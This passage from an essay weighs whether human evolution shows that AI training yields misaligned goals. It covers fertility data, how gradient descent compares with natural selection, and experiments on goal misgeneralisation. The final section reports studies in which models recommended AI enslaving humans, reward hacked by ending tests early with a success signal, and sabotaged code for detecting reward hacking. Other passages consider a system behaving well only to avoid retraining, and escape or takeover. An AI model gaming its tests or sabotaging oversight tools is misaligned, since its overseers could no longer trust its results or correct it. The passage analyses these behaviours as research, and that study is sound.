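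The reply works against people who doubt that a mismatch is possible, but it doesn't show that one is likely. It also doesn't identify the cause of the mismatch. If people have proxy goals because their ancestors' brains could not represent fitness, the human case provides little evidence about an AI system that can represent its training objective.

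## Whether humans count as a failure by evolution's measure

The argument from evolution to AI relies on the premise that humans do not aim at fitness. Its proponents usually cite contraception as evidence. Critics answer that a species with more than eight billion members is hard to call a failure. The two sides mostly agree about the facts but measure different things.

### Fertility today

Without migration, a population needs about 2.1 births per woman to keep its size. Two children replace their parents, and the extra 0.1 mostly makes up for children who die young. The United Nations' latest estimates, *World Population Prospects 2024*, put global fertility at 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990. *Startling Math of TFR* (2026), a policy note from the bank MUFG, lists the UN's 2026 estimates for the 20 largest economies. Only Saudi Arabia, at 2.27, is above 2.1. India is at 1.93, and the lowest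 is 0.76.

The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick concluded in August 2026 that global fertility had probably fallen below replacement that year, according to *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time*. Their estimate is closer to the UN's than it looks, because more children die young in poor countries, which puts the replacement level for the whole world somewhat above 2.1 births per woman.

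Poverty can't explain these figures. Singapore is one of the richest countries in Asia, and IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* puts its fertility rate at 0.87 in 2025, down from 1.24 a decade earlier. Its government has committed almost S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives for the 2026 financial year.

Modern contraception has separated sex from reproduction, which is one evolutionary explanation for the decline in fertility (listed as "adaptive lag" in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*), but it can explain only part of that decline. Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002), in *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility*, date the first large declines to the early 19th century in France and to between 1880 and 1920 in most of Europe and North America, long before the pill.

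Kaplan and colleagues propose that people evolved to invest more in each child when the investment brings a greater return. Among foragers, all wealth was food, and a well-fed mother conceived again sooner, so extra wealth led to more children. Money broke this link because people can spend it on schooling and consumer goods instead. As wages came to depend on education, parents invested more in themselves and in each child, started families later and aimed for fewer children. Some who delayed had fewer children than they wanted because the ability to conceive declines with age, so low fertility does not exactly reflect what people want.

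### Whether small families leave more descendants later

Having few children could still maximise fitness. A couple whose two children each raise four has eight grandchildren, while a couple whose five children each raise one has five. Birds make roughly this trade-off when they lay eggs, and some anthropologists have suggested that modern parents do the same. On this view, passing wealth down to a few children eventually produces more descendants.

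In 1995, Kaplan's team tested whether having fewer children leads to more grandchildren, in a study of more than 7,000 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico. Men with fewer children had better-educated and better-paid ones, but the men with the most children had the most grandchildren.

The result might have been different after a few more generations. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, followed about 14,000 people born at a hospital in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929, and used national registers to trace their descendants up to 2009. They knew how many children each person's parents had. For each generation they recorded school marks, university entrance, income, survival to 16, marriage before 40 and number of children.

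People from families with seven or more children had school marks 0.33 standard deviations below those of people from families with one or two, and were much less likely to go to university. The grandchildren and great-grandchildren of small families also had social advantages, though these generally shrank over time. But the descendants of small families did not reproduce more successfully than others.

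Without such an advantage, small families can't catch up. Suppose one couple has seven children, another has two, and every child goes on to have 1.7, the average for the people in the Uppsala study. The first couple has about 12 grandchildren and the second 3.4. To match the first couple's total, each child in the small family would need to have about six children. A smaller advantage would be enough if it lasted. If the small family's descendants had 20% more children than the large family's in every generation, they would outnumber them after seven more generations. The Swedish data show no sign of such an advantage.

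Goodman and colleagues also estimated the long-term fitness of the people born in Uppsala. They multiplied each living descendant's expected number of future children by the descendant's relatedness to the original person, then added up the results. A person's number of children strongly predicted this total, so counting children is a reasonable way to measure fitness in a modern population.

The study compares families that chose different sizes, so parents of seven may also have passed on a liking for large families, which could hide a real disadvantage of growing up with six siblings. Even so, the evidence from both countries is against the idea that small families are a long-term strategy for fitness.

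### Success in numbers

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell (2023) argues that critics of human behaviour focus on details when only overall fitness matters. He measures fitness roughly by how many copies of a species' genes exist, and by that measure humans score more than 10,000 times higher than a typical great ape species. If intelligence regularly led creatures away from fitness, he would expect to find traces of clever species that had stopped reproducing, such as ruined cities built by early relatives of the elephant, but nobody has found any.

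The lack of ruins is weak evidence, because there would also be none if no other species had ever developed advanced technology. And Cannell acknowledges that a species that had died out in this way would not be around to discuss it.

A more basic objection is that selection within a species favours genes that become more common relative to their alternatives, whether or not the population grows. The population can even shrink as a result, as it can when defectors take over in a prisoner's dilemma. The pseudonymous writer TekhneMakre made this argument in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), a dialogue with Cannell. A reader of Cannell's essay objected that, on this measure, a gene that reduced a population from a million to ten would be a complete success if all ten carried it. Selection can have this result, although it sounds absurd. Cannell argues that selection between groups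 and species works against such genes. TekhneMakre thinks such selection contributed very little to the design of humans compared with selection among individuals, and most biologists would probably agree.

The 2026 essay *The Evolution Argument Sucks* also defends human drives on the grounds that most people want future people like themselves to exist, and that a species more obsessed with babies might never have built the industrial civilisation that let the population grow so large. If so, a stronger urge to reproduce would have led to fewer humans. Its author concedes that this is the essay's most speculative argument, and it is hard to see how anyone could test it.

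UN projections also limit what we can conclude from present population numbers. The UN expects the population to grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then slowly decline. A quarter of humanity already lives in a country whose population has peaked. Cannell refuses to count future decline against humans, since the argument is supposed to rest on history. That is fair, but for the same reason he can't assume that present numbers will last.

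### What people give up

Soares separates the claim that humans do not maximise inclusive fitness from the claim that an AI that related to human values much as humans relate to fitness would be bad for us. He thinks the first claim should be uncontroversial, because people regularly give up fitness for other things.

Soares asks readers to imagine an offer to replace their enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that did the same work better, for example by guiding them to safe places with plenty of food. If losing the enjoyment made them less attractive to partners, the offer would exactly compensate for that. Someone who wanted only fitness would accept, but most people would refuse, and not because they expected to have fewer grandchildren. Soares agrees that people love their children, but argues that they would go on loving them even if doing so no longer served their genes.

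Sperm donation is a real case of the same kind. The writer Gwern points out that some donors have hundreds of children and are unusual only in wanting them. Another commenter in the same discussion estimates that donating over the internet costs about $125 a time, with a 10% chance of pregnancy per cycle, or about $1,250 per pregnancy. Hardly any men donate, although few ways of increasing their fitness are as cheap.

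Cannell replies that some men do donate sperm, and that evolution has never depended on every individual succeeding. In many species, most individuals leave no offspring. But unlike an animal that starves before breeding, a man who knows he could have more children and would rather play video games is evidence about goals. His choice is still poor evidence of how far humanity as a whole falls short, because the demand for donor sperm is limited and most men could not have hundreds of children by donating.

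Soares's second claim is that two goals can diverge as an agent gains more options. When it has few, both goals may call for much the same actions. With more, the best option for one goal is often extreme and may be terrible for the other. An AI that valued human welfare only as much as people value fitness might look after people while that also served its other goals. It might stop once it found a better way to achieve those goals, just as people use contraception when they want sex without children.

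Cannell thinks humans are a success by evolution's measure, because people pursuing their own goals have greatly increased the number of copies of human genes. He also expects many AI systems to share power, so that their differences from human values would partly cancel out. But he accepts that his analogy fails if a single system takes over. He compares that case to one medieval person gaining magical control of the world, and gives a 50% to 90% chance that the resulting world would still score reasonably well on fitness. The remaining 10% to 50% chance of failure would be alarming if the measure were human survival, as Cannell acknowledges.

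Soares's conclusion doesn't follow from the human case alone either. People care strongly about their own children, even though this is only one of their many goals. An AI that cared as strongly about living people might treat them well, whatever its other goals were. How bad the outcome would be depends on which human values the AI had picked up and how much weight it gave them.

### A target that moves

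Kaj Sotala's *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* questions whether humans were selected for fitness. Sotala imagines breeding moths for a light colour. Of 100 moths, all 36 with two copies of the "light" allele breed, as do 36 of the 48 with one copy and 8 of the 16 with none. If each breeding moth contributes 100 eggs or sperm, the light allele has a fitness of 45 and the dark one 32.5. These numbers measure how strongly the breeder favours light moths. It would be strange to say that the breeder was selecting for fitness, since whatever anyone selects for will have the highest fitness.

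Sotala argues that nature works in the same way, except that what it selects for keeps changing. When soot blackened English trees, selection began to favour dark peppered moths, and when the air became cleaner it favoured light ones again. Some bacteria go through a similar cycle, in which they first gain by making a toxin and its antidote while their rivals have no defence. Once every survivor is immune, making the toxin wastes energy, and later so does making the antidote. When the antidote has disappeared, the toxin becomes useful again.

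On this view, evolution selected humans for particular desires, including desires for sex, children and looking after children, and humans still have them. Sotala cites a 2022 study in which only 22% of people neither had children nor wanted any. People have always weighed children against other things. Among the Ache, foragers in Paraguay, parents killed about a fifth of their children, and among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, researchers recorded 54 infanticides in 141 births. If modern life resembles foraging more than farming in how much of a burden children are to their parents, then small families may be an old response to conditions humans have faced before.

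Commenters raised good objections to both halves of this. One replied that if a breeder chose a colour by drawing it from a hat, the moths' fitness would depend on that choice. In nature, the favoured colour depends on fitness. Dark moths spread because birds overlooked them and they survived to breed, and survival and reproduction mattered just as much when the favoured colour changed. Similarly, AlphaGo, the program that learned to play the board game Go, may have been rewarded for a tactic only until its opponents learned to counter it, but it was always trained to win.

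Gwern objected that infanticide is a very poor substitute for contraception, because pregnancy is dangerous and uses a lot of energy. Another commenter noted that forager societies did not have fertility below replacement. Whatever rule people use to decide how many children to have, it now gives a different result.

In his replies, Sotala accepts that a creature will keep pursuing an evolved goal even when doing so no longer has the effects that led to the goal's selection. He rejects only the stronger claim that human behaviour has changed beyond recognition from what selection favoured. He thinks people overestimate the mismatch, and the persistence of parental love supports him on this point.

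### Whether selection will restore large families

If a wish for many children runs in families, it should spread. Some readers of Cannell's essay expected high-fertility groups such as the Amish to eventually make up most of the world's population. Others replied that differences in fertility are mostly cultural and that no group is immune to outside influence.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of women belong to a group that averages three children, the rest average 1.6, and the replacement rate is 2.1. If all children keep to the average of their parents' group, the population falls to about 53% of its original size after four generations. By the fifth generation the large-family group is the majority, and after nine the population is larger than it was at the start.

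Now suppose some of the group's children adopt the habits of the majority. The group can grow only if it keeps more than 70% of them, since 70% of three is 2.1. If it keeps 60%, its share of the population rises to about 14% and stays there, while the whole population shrinks by 14% each generation.

Demographic models have shown both that fertility can recover and that it can stay low, depending on their assumptions. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely in the foreseeable future* (Collins and Page, 2019) replaces the UN's assumption that fertility in rich countries settles around a long-term average. In its model, children from large families make up a growing proportion of each generation and partly share their parents' tendency to have more children, so fertility rises and the world's population ends up larger than the UN expects. *Correlations in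 fertility across generations* (Kolk, Cownden and Enquist, 2014) finds a similar rise, but also shows that low fertility can persist if new lifestyles with few children keep appearing quickly enough.

Genes might also have the opposite effect. *Current global status of male reproductive health* suggests that assisted conception may keep genes for poor fertility in the population. But these genes affect whether people can conceive, not how many children they want. Assisted conception may even help a strong desire for children to spread, since people who want children badly are the most likely to seek treatment.

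A recovery would reduce the lag between human behaviour and modern conditions, but it would not make people aim at fitness. Selection would probably give them a stronger desire for babies, which is another proxy. That desire could also fail if, for example, people satisfied it with something that only resembled a baby.

### Choosing a yardstick

The verdict on humans depends on what is being counted.

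| Yardstick | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Species, present numbers | 8.2 billion people in 2024 | Great success |
| Species, long run | Projected peak in the mid-2080s, unknown after that | Open |
| Gene, relative frequency | Some variants gain share and others lose it | No overall verdict |
| Individual, number of children | Low fertility even where people could afford more | Well short of what is possible |
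| Individual, later descendants | Small families did not catch up in Sweden | Short of what is possible |
| Individual, motive | People want children, but give up fitness for other things | Fitness is not the goal |

The spread of gene variants can't show whether humans as a whole are failing, because the shares of a gene's variants always add up to 100%, so one can lose only if another gains. A similar problem arises for individuals if fitness is measured relative to the population. If every couple had one child, the average person would still have average relative fitness, even as the population halved. Saying that people fall short therefore requires comparing how much they reproduce with how much they could have.

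The argument about AI is about goals, so the relevant measure is people's motives. After the dialogue with Cannell, TekhneMakre stopped describing humans as misaligned with evolution, because evolution has no plans or wishes to violate. He kept the claim that a process can select strongly for one thing and produce a capable agent that tries to achieve another. This version of the premise holds, because people can understand fitness and almost none of them make it their goal. It would still hold if the population doubled, or if everyone had four children for the pleasure of having them. It does not imply that human goals are far from fitness, because a couple who stop at two children so that they can pay for both to go to university are still putting much of their effort into their offspring.

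## Whether training an AI resembles natural selection

The argument from evolution to AI works only if training resembles natural selection in the ways that affect goals. Both are local searches, which make small changes to what already exists and aren't guided by better designs further away. Researchers have proved that the two are equivalent in some simple cases.

### The equations side by side

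When selection acts on a trait such as laying date, the mean trait changes in each generation by its additive genetic variance times the selection gradient. Gradient descent follows a similar rule:

change in parameter = learning rate × downward slope of the error

The learning rate is a small fraction that engineers choose, such as 0.05 in the toy network described earlier. Both rules multiply a slope by a step size, but one increases fitness while the other reduces error. Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, writes that the biologists' equation "is literally gradient ascent". *Geometric framework for biological evolution* (2026) likewise treats negative fitness as the error that evolution reduces.

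With several traits, the size of the step in one trait also depends on selection on the others. Suppose selection favours earlier laying with a gradient of 0.1, while the gradient for body size is zero. Both traits have a variance of 0.5, and some genes make birds both earlier and smaller, which gives a covariance of 0.3. In one generation the birds lay 0.05 earlier and shrink by 0.03. Plain gradient descent would not move a parameter whose slope was zero.

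Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, fits both processes into one formula:

change = *Mf* + *b* + *ξ*

Here *f* is usually the slope of performance, *M* rescales the step, *b* covers additional effects such as momentum (a tendency to keep moving in the same direction), and *ξ* is noise. In natural selection, *M* consists of the variances and covariances of the traits. Adam, a popular algorithm for training networks, calculates *M* from the slopes at recent steps.

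Frank derives the formula from the Price equation and describes it as a mathematical structure, not a hypothesis that data could refute. The formula also covers Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising beliefs from evidence, so it is too general to determine whether two processes produce similar goals.

### When mutation becomes gradient descent

*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) analyses a simple way to train a network by mutation. Each step adds a small random number to each parameter and keeps the change only if the error does not rise. The paper proves that, as the mutations become very small, the network follows a noisy version of gradient descent in which the average step length is the same whether the slope is steep or shallow. If the rule sometimes accepts mutations that raise the error too, the average path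 matches ordinary gradient descent.

In the toy network with a single parameter *w*, for example, the error falls as *w* rises from 1 towards 3. About half of mutations raise *w* and survive. If mutations have a standard deviation of 0.01, *w* rises by 0.004 per mutation on average, so it takes about 200 mutations to get from 1 to 1.8, which gradient descent did in one step.

Whitelam and colleagues also tested the result on networks that learned to reproduce a sine wave. In a network with 90 parameters, individual mutation runs fluctuated around the path of gradient descent, and the average of 1,000 runs stayed close to it. The match also held for a deeper network with 7,489 parameters.

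For natural selection itself to work like this, several conditions have to hold:

- Each genotype has a fixed fitness, whatever the rest of the population is like.
- Genotypes vary continuously, like the parameters of a network.
- Mutations are tiny and equally likely in every direction.
- Each mutation takes over or dies out before the next one arises.

The match can still hold with recombination if the population mixes freely and mutations have tiny effects. But real populations break all four conditions to some degree. For example, a cooperator's fitness in a prisoner's dilemma depends on how many others cooperate, and changing one DNA letter is a discrete step.

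The noise also differs. Engineers usually estimate the slopes from a small random batch of training examples, so one batch may push two parameters up together and the next may push both down. In Whitelam and colleagues' procedure, each parameter mutates independently. Grimmer works out what noise an asexual population would produce and proves that several standard training algorithms faithfully simulate evolution once engineers add that noise, though Adam also needs a change to its momentum.

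*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) counts gradient descent on random batches as a form of cumulative selection, but considers the objection that its variation is not random, because the slope determines which way the parameters move. Work by Whitelam and colleagues suggests that this difference matters less for goals than it seems to. Where their result holds, mutation produces the same network on average as gradient descent, so it would also produce the same goals. If training and evolution lead to different goals, the more likely reasons are differences in what each process adjusts, what it rewards and who controls it.

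### Evolution shapes a learner

Natural selection changes genomes, and genomes build brains that then learn for decades. Gradient descent changes the network that does the thinking. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, and Steven Byrnes, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, both regard this as a major flaw in the comparison. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's.)

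Byrnes proposes a different mapping, in which the genome corresponds to the training code that engineers write, a lifetime of learning corresponds to training, and natural selection corresponds to the engineers' work of designing and testing the code.

| In nature | In the evolution analogy | In the rival mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | AI research |
| Genome | Trained parameters | Training code, including the reward |
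| Lifetime learning | Learning while in use | Gradient descent |
| Adult | System in use | Trained system |

Byrnes expects people to design the learning algorithm of an AGI, rather than find it by automated search. Automated search is good at finding programs that are quick to run and extremely complicated, such as those that recognise trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms are slow to run, so testing millions of them would take too long. They also rest on a few fairly simple principles that people can work out.

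Both mappings apply to language models. People wrote the algorithm that trains them, as Byrnes expected. But a trained model can also learn a new task from instructions and examples in its input, with no change to its parameters, and gradient descent produced that ability. Byrnes acknowledged this kind of learning in GPT-3, a 2020 language model, but doubted that it would be enough for AGI.

Pope uses the difference to explain why human abilities grew so suddenly. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. For most of history, nearly everything an animal learned died with it. Once people could teach their children, passing on even one part in 10,000 of that learning would have made culture advance about 100,000 times as fast as genes. AI developers have no similar gain available, because they already use most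 of their computing power on long training runs. This is a good reply to Soares, who uses human history to predict a sudden jump in ability, but it doesn't address which goals a system ends up with.

On goals, Pope objects that a person born today learns from scratch in the modern world. She and her ancestors are therefore the products of two separate training runs, not a single system that evolution trained in one environment and then moved to another. So he thinks the difference in their behaviour is no evidence of how a trained AI system will act in new conditions.

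That is convincing for acquired tastes but less so for innate ones. A newborn's liking for sweetness evolved under one food supply and now operates under another, even though the newborn has not changed environments.

How much this difference matters also depends on how much of human psychology comes from learning. In an answer to CuriousApe11 in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), Byrnes says that evolution mostly designed a learning algorithm. He says a rival school, which includes the psychologist Steven Pinker as well as Cosmides and Tooby, gives lifetime learning a smaller role, and he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are closer to that school. The original analogy fits better if genes specify more of the mind.

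The human genome has about 3 billion letters, far too few to set each of the brain's trillions of connections. Gradient descent adjusts a neural network's connections directly, so it doesn't have this limit. Of the four possible causes of a mismatch, this difference mainly affects constrained design, making it less likely to apply to AI.

Comparing AI training to lifetime learning instead of evolution still leaves a mismatch between the training criterion and the resulting goals. The criterion is then whatever the brain's reward circuits respond to, and people don't simply pursue that either. Most people would refuse to press a button that gave them endless pleasure but killed someone they loved. But their goals are fairly easy to relate to what they found rewarding. Someone who grew up loving dogs, for example, would probably not use great power to get rid of dogs. This comparison therefore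 makes learned goals look more predictable than the comparison with evolution does, but not identical to the reward.

### Every parameter on every batch

Evolution gets very little information from each life. An animal leaves some number of offspring, and that number doesn't show which of its genes helped. Gradient descent, by contrast, calculates a separate slope for every parameter on every batch of examples.

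Gradient descent is far more efficient than random mutation. Suppose a network has a million parameters and every mutation changes all of them at random. Even when a mutation reduces the error, on average less than a thousandth of the distance it moves the network is in the direction that reduces the error fastest. A gradient step is entirely in that direction, at least for the batch of data used to compute it.

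Selection can also fail to remove small flaws. The formula for genetic drift given earlier implies that a mutation that lowers fitness by 0.01% is still 90% as likely to take over a population of 1,000 as one with no effect. Gradient descent can correct such a flaw if the slopes are consistent from batch to batch. It should therefore be better than evolution at removing habits that slightly reduce performance in training, including proxy goals that occasionally lower the score.

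Training can't remove a goal that doesn't lower the system's training score, such as seeking green things in mazes where the exit is always green. Faster correction weakens the argument that training will get stuck on a lower-scoring goal, but it doesn't help training choose between goals that score equally well.

However, more detailed feedback can break ties between programs that would otherwise score equally well. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue by Zack Davis, the optimist Simplicia argues this against the pessimist Doomimir. She says evolution selected only for the spread of genes, so the simplest creature that did well could have all sorts of odd drives, whereas developers can supply billions of examples of the output they want. A network that learns to predict text, for instance, gets a score for every word, and each score rules out some of the programs that would have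 done well on the other words.

Doomimir replies that developers then put the network through reinforcement learning. A reward may arrive only at the end of a long task, which makes it more like a count of offspring. Simplicia answers that developers often penalise the model for straying far from what it would have written before this stage, so reinforcement mostly adjusts behaviour learned from human text. Her answer is strongest when the reinforcement stage is short. The more of its ability a system gets from reinforcement, the less the human text constrains how it succeeds.

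### Local minima in large networks

A local minimum is the equivalent of a local peak for a process that goes downhill. If AI training often stopped at a bad local minimum, Yudkowsky's explanation of human tastes would apply directly to AI.

Large networks seldom get stuck at bad minima, and a rough calculation suggests why. At a point where all the slopes are zero, the error may curve upwards or downwards in each direction, and the point is a minimum only if the error curves upwards in all of them. If the directions were independent and equally likely to curve either way, such a point in a network with 100 parameters would have about a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of being a minimum, and real networks have billions of parameters. The directions aren't independent, and more of them tend to curve upwards as the error falls, so minima do occur, but mostly where the error is already low. Biologists' extra-dimensional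 bypasses rely on the same idea, that more directions provide more ways out.

Training also differs from natural selection because engineers can redesign a network to make it easier to train, whereas nobody redesigned the genetic code to help animals evolve. Simplicia describes how very deep networks used to be hard to train because their error landscape had countless tiny peaks. Engineers made the landscape much smoother by adding connections that skip some of the layers.

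Whitelam and colleagues point out that a search that never accepts a rise in error may fail to reach the lowest possible error. Reinforcement learning has a further problem, because the system learns only from actions it has tried.

Suppose an agent plays a game with ten junctions in a row. If it turns left at the first, it gets 1 point and the game ends. If it turns right at all ten, it gets 100 points, but a left turn at any later junction ends the game with no points. An untrained agent turns at random, so going right at the first junction earns it 0.2 points on average (100 ÷ 512). Training therefore reinforces going left. Once the agent goes left 99% of the time, its chance of getting the 100 points is 1 in 51,200 per game. Going right at the first junction would earn more on average only if the agent already turned right at least 60% of the time at each of the other nine.

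Developers can reduce this problem by rewarding an agent for exploring or by showing it successful games. But reinforcement learning can still leave even a network with billions of parameters stuck with a mediocre strategy, so a stuck search remains a possible explanation there. It is a much weaker explanation for a network that learns to predict text, because every example comes with the right answer.

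The scarcity of bad minima is also better evidence that a large network will score well in training than that it will learn the intended goal. Many different parameter settings can produce the same low error, and networks with these settings may behave differently on new inputs. Training can therefore be easy even when several goals would score equally well.

Training favours some of these settings over others. Simplicia says that networks favour simple functions, and gives the example of one that learned a general method for modular addition (in which numbers wrap around, as on a clock) instead of memorising the answers. Doomimir accepts that the shortest program for such sums would probably work on larger numbers too, but does not accept that the simplest goal consistent with some training data will be the one the developers intended. Both are right about their own examples, because a short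 program can do modular addition, but nobody knows whether "do what the developers intended" can be specified as briefly.

### Breeders and developers

Some critics of Yudkowsky and Soares's book prefer to compare AI training to selective breeding, because developers choose the training data and the reward, test the result, and can train again. No one was overseeing human evolution to notice that people were developing a taste for sugar and adjust the food supply.

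Dogs are their most encouraging example. People have bred dogs for thousands of years to live and work with humans. Dogs have smaller adrenal glands and lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves, and seeing a human face makes them release a lot of oxytocin, a hormone linked to bonding. Most breeds rarely attack people unprovoked. Breeders wanted friendly, useful animals and mostly got them, whether or not dogs maximise their fitness.

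Whether training resembles natural selection also affects which drives we should expect AI systems to have. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical paper about natural selection and AI, calls it plausible that aliens would share human vices such as selfishness and a hunger for dominance, because natural selection is ruthlessly competitive. Optimists about AI think the analogy fails here, because a developer, like a breeder, can select for gentleness over dominance.

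But breeders don't always get what they want. *The Standard Analogy* gives two examples. Breeders hoped that selecting insects for small populations would make them breed less, but it led them to eat one another's larvae. Selecting the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop produced bullies that made their neighbours lay fewer.

The arithmetic behind the second failure is like that of the prisoner's dilemma. In an invented example, a coop holds ten peaceful hens that each lay six eggs a week. A bully lays seven but reduces every other hen's output by half an egg. If a bully replaces one of the ten, she is the best layer in the coop, so the breeder keeps her daughters, although the coop's total has dropped from 60 to 56.5. When all ten hens are bullies, each lays 2.5 and the total is 25. A breeder who compared whole coops would have avoided this. The hens did what their breeder selected for,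 so this is closer to outer misalignment than to a learned goal that differs from the selection criterion.

Dogs are also an easy case because a dog can't understand what its breeder wants and behave well merely to have puppies, whereas an AI system might behave well merely to avoid being retrained. No dog has had the power to overrule people either. If dogs became far more intelligent than us and kept their present affections, they might look after us, or they might create companions they liked better.

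In other ways, the comparison with breeding understates what developers can do. Breeders mostly work with variation that already exists and wait a generation for each result. Simplicia doubts that anyone could breed an animal to speak perfect English, which language models learn from scratch.

Developers can also reuse what they have learned. Pope lists eight methods for making models behave as intended and eleven technical advances that made models more capable. He does not expect any of the 88 pairings of a method with an advance to fail catastrophically, though he thinks researchers should measure how much the methods and advances interfere with each other. Methods that depend on a network's internal structure are the main exception to this reuse, since a new design may make them useless.

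Control over training weakens two of the four causes, a changed environment and tied goals, because developers can change the data once they recognise the problem. But they also need to be able to stage the relevant situation safely, which is hard if the behaviour in question is what a system would do with a real chance to escape human control. Pope himself sees more risk in systems that keep gathering and refining their own training data, rather than using data chosen by developers, because the feedback could lead them away from human values.

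### Understanding the objective

Selection can act only on differences between individuals, and ancestral humans could not differ in how much they cared about inclusive fitness because none of them had the concept. A language model, by contrast, can explain inclusive fitness on request, and it can learn from written documents how its developers want it to behave.

The clearest weakness in the appeal to constrained design is that a system that can represent its training objective need not rely on a substitute as crude as sweetness.

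The order of events differs too. On Yudkowsky's account, rewards came long before planning in evolution. A language model usually learns about people, promises and harm from text before reinforcement learning begins, so it already has the ideas that developers want it to care about when the rewards start, and an early proxy has less of a head start. An agent that learns by reinforcement from the beginning, like the one in the mazes, lacks this advantage.

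Understanding a goal is different from having it. People can understand fitness without trying to maximise it, and a language model that has memorised a code of conduct can still write convincing dialogue for a character who breaks every rule in it. To give a system a goal, training has to make its understanding of that goal guide what it does, including in situations that training never covered.

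Understanding the objective also creates a new way for different goals to produce equally rewarded behaviour. A system that can represent what its developers reward can score perfectly because it shares their aims, or because a perfect score helps it achieve some other aim, as in the grid example described earlier. This ability makes the right goal possible, but it also makes a wrong goal harder to detect from behaviour.

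### Whether the differences matter

Doomimir admits that gradient descent and natural selection differ, but thinks the differences are irrelevant to his point that nobody should assume that rewarding a system for something will make the system want it. His point doesn't depend on genomes, mutations or local minima, and none of the differences above refutes it, because tied goals can occur under any search that selects only on results.

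Simplicia agrees that it is "a really dumb idea" to assume a system will simply adopt its reward as its goal, but denies that anyone needs this assumption. She thinks developers instead need to predict what a particular kind of training will produce, and that they can learn to do so. She suggests that aliens who studied early humans could have predicted that later humans would care about sex, sugar and fun rather than gene frequencies.

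Doomimir goes further than his lesson when he expects the goals of the first AGI to bear no resemblance to its training objective. He suggests that a good future may require getting 100 bits of information about those goals exactly right, which a random choice would do about once in 10³⁰ attempts. But training does not choose goals at random, and Simplicia suspects that an approximately right goal would preserve much of what people value. How common and how large mismatches will be depends on the data, the feedback and the network's bias toward simple solutions, which are also where training differs most from evolution.

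Pope would drop the comparison. He imagines a carmaker whose cars sometimes explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers have nothing to learn from this, since they know the cause and don't use landmines. He thinks evolution's failure likewise had causes that no sensible developer would reproduce, such as giving the learning brain vastly more updates than the process that designed it. His reasoning is sound if those were the only causes, but an AI system can acquire a tied goal without any of them, as the agent in the green-exit mazes does.

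Other critics argue that analogies were reasonable before anyone had trained a capable AI system, but that researchers can now study such systems directly. The comparison with evolution has also been more useful for explaining results than for predicting them. Its defenders point out, for example, that bacteria resistant to an antibiotic often grow more slowly when the drug is absent, much as networks trained to withstand misleading inputs are often less accurate on ordinary ones. But they drew this parallel after researchers had already found the loss of accuracy, and the analogy doesn't help an engineer choose between two versions of the Adam optimiser.

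Doomimir's best answer is that evolution is the only process known to have produced general intelligence by search, and that today's systems may behave well only because they are still too weak to do otherwise. That is a reason to be careful about extrapolating from experiments on these systems, but extrapolating from humans requires at least as much care. Human evolution happened once, under conditions that nobody can vary, while researchers can train the same network a hundred times, change one thing about the data, and count how often it learns the wrong goal.

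## What experiments show about the goals that training produces

The best-known experiment on learned goals uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to dodge monsters and lava to reach a coin. In Langosco and colleagues' *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the agent's only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still skilfully reached the end of the level but often missed the coin.

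*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with the coin in the middle of the level, and the agent typically ignored it. Reaching the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward in training, just as seeking exits and seeking green things did in the maze example.

Langosco and colleagues found that agents were less likely to ignore the coin if they had encountered randomly placed coins more often during training. In the 2022 experiment, placing coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level during training was enough for the agent to collect them wherever they later appeared. *CoinRun* (2023) describes another agent that came to pursue the coin by continuing to learn in the changed levels, without any information about reward there.

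The CoinRun experiment shows that real networks can learn the wrong goal when two goals earn the same reward in training. But the agent has no concept of a reward or of what its developers want, so the result provides little evidence about which goal a language model would learn in such a case.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-4o, training it further on a small set of 6,000 answers to programming requests. The answers contained security flaws and did not mention them. The resulting model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, for example recommending that AI enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model.

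The effect disappeared when the users in the examples requested insecure code for a computer security class. The code was equally flawed, so the model had apparently learned something from the dishonesty of the original answers, not just from the flaws. However, Betley, Tan and colleagues trained the model to imitate examples, so their study doesn't show what happens when a model discovers bad behaviour and is rewarded for it.

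*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, an Anthropic study from November 2025, examined a model that learned to reward hack, which means earning a high score in a way the developers did not intend. The researchers taught the model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks that were open to such cheating. For example, the model could end the test program early with a signal that means success. As the model learned to cheat, it also became more willing to deceive people and cooperate with malicious users. When the researchers asked it to help with code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

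Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of this wider misbehaviour, although the model still cheated. The same act can therefore teach a model different things, depending on whether it breaks an instruction. The researchers chose the tasks because they were easy to cheat on, so the study shows that learning to cheat can lead to wider misbehaviour, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

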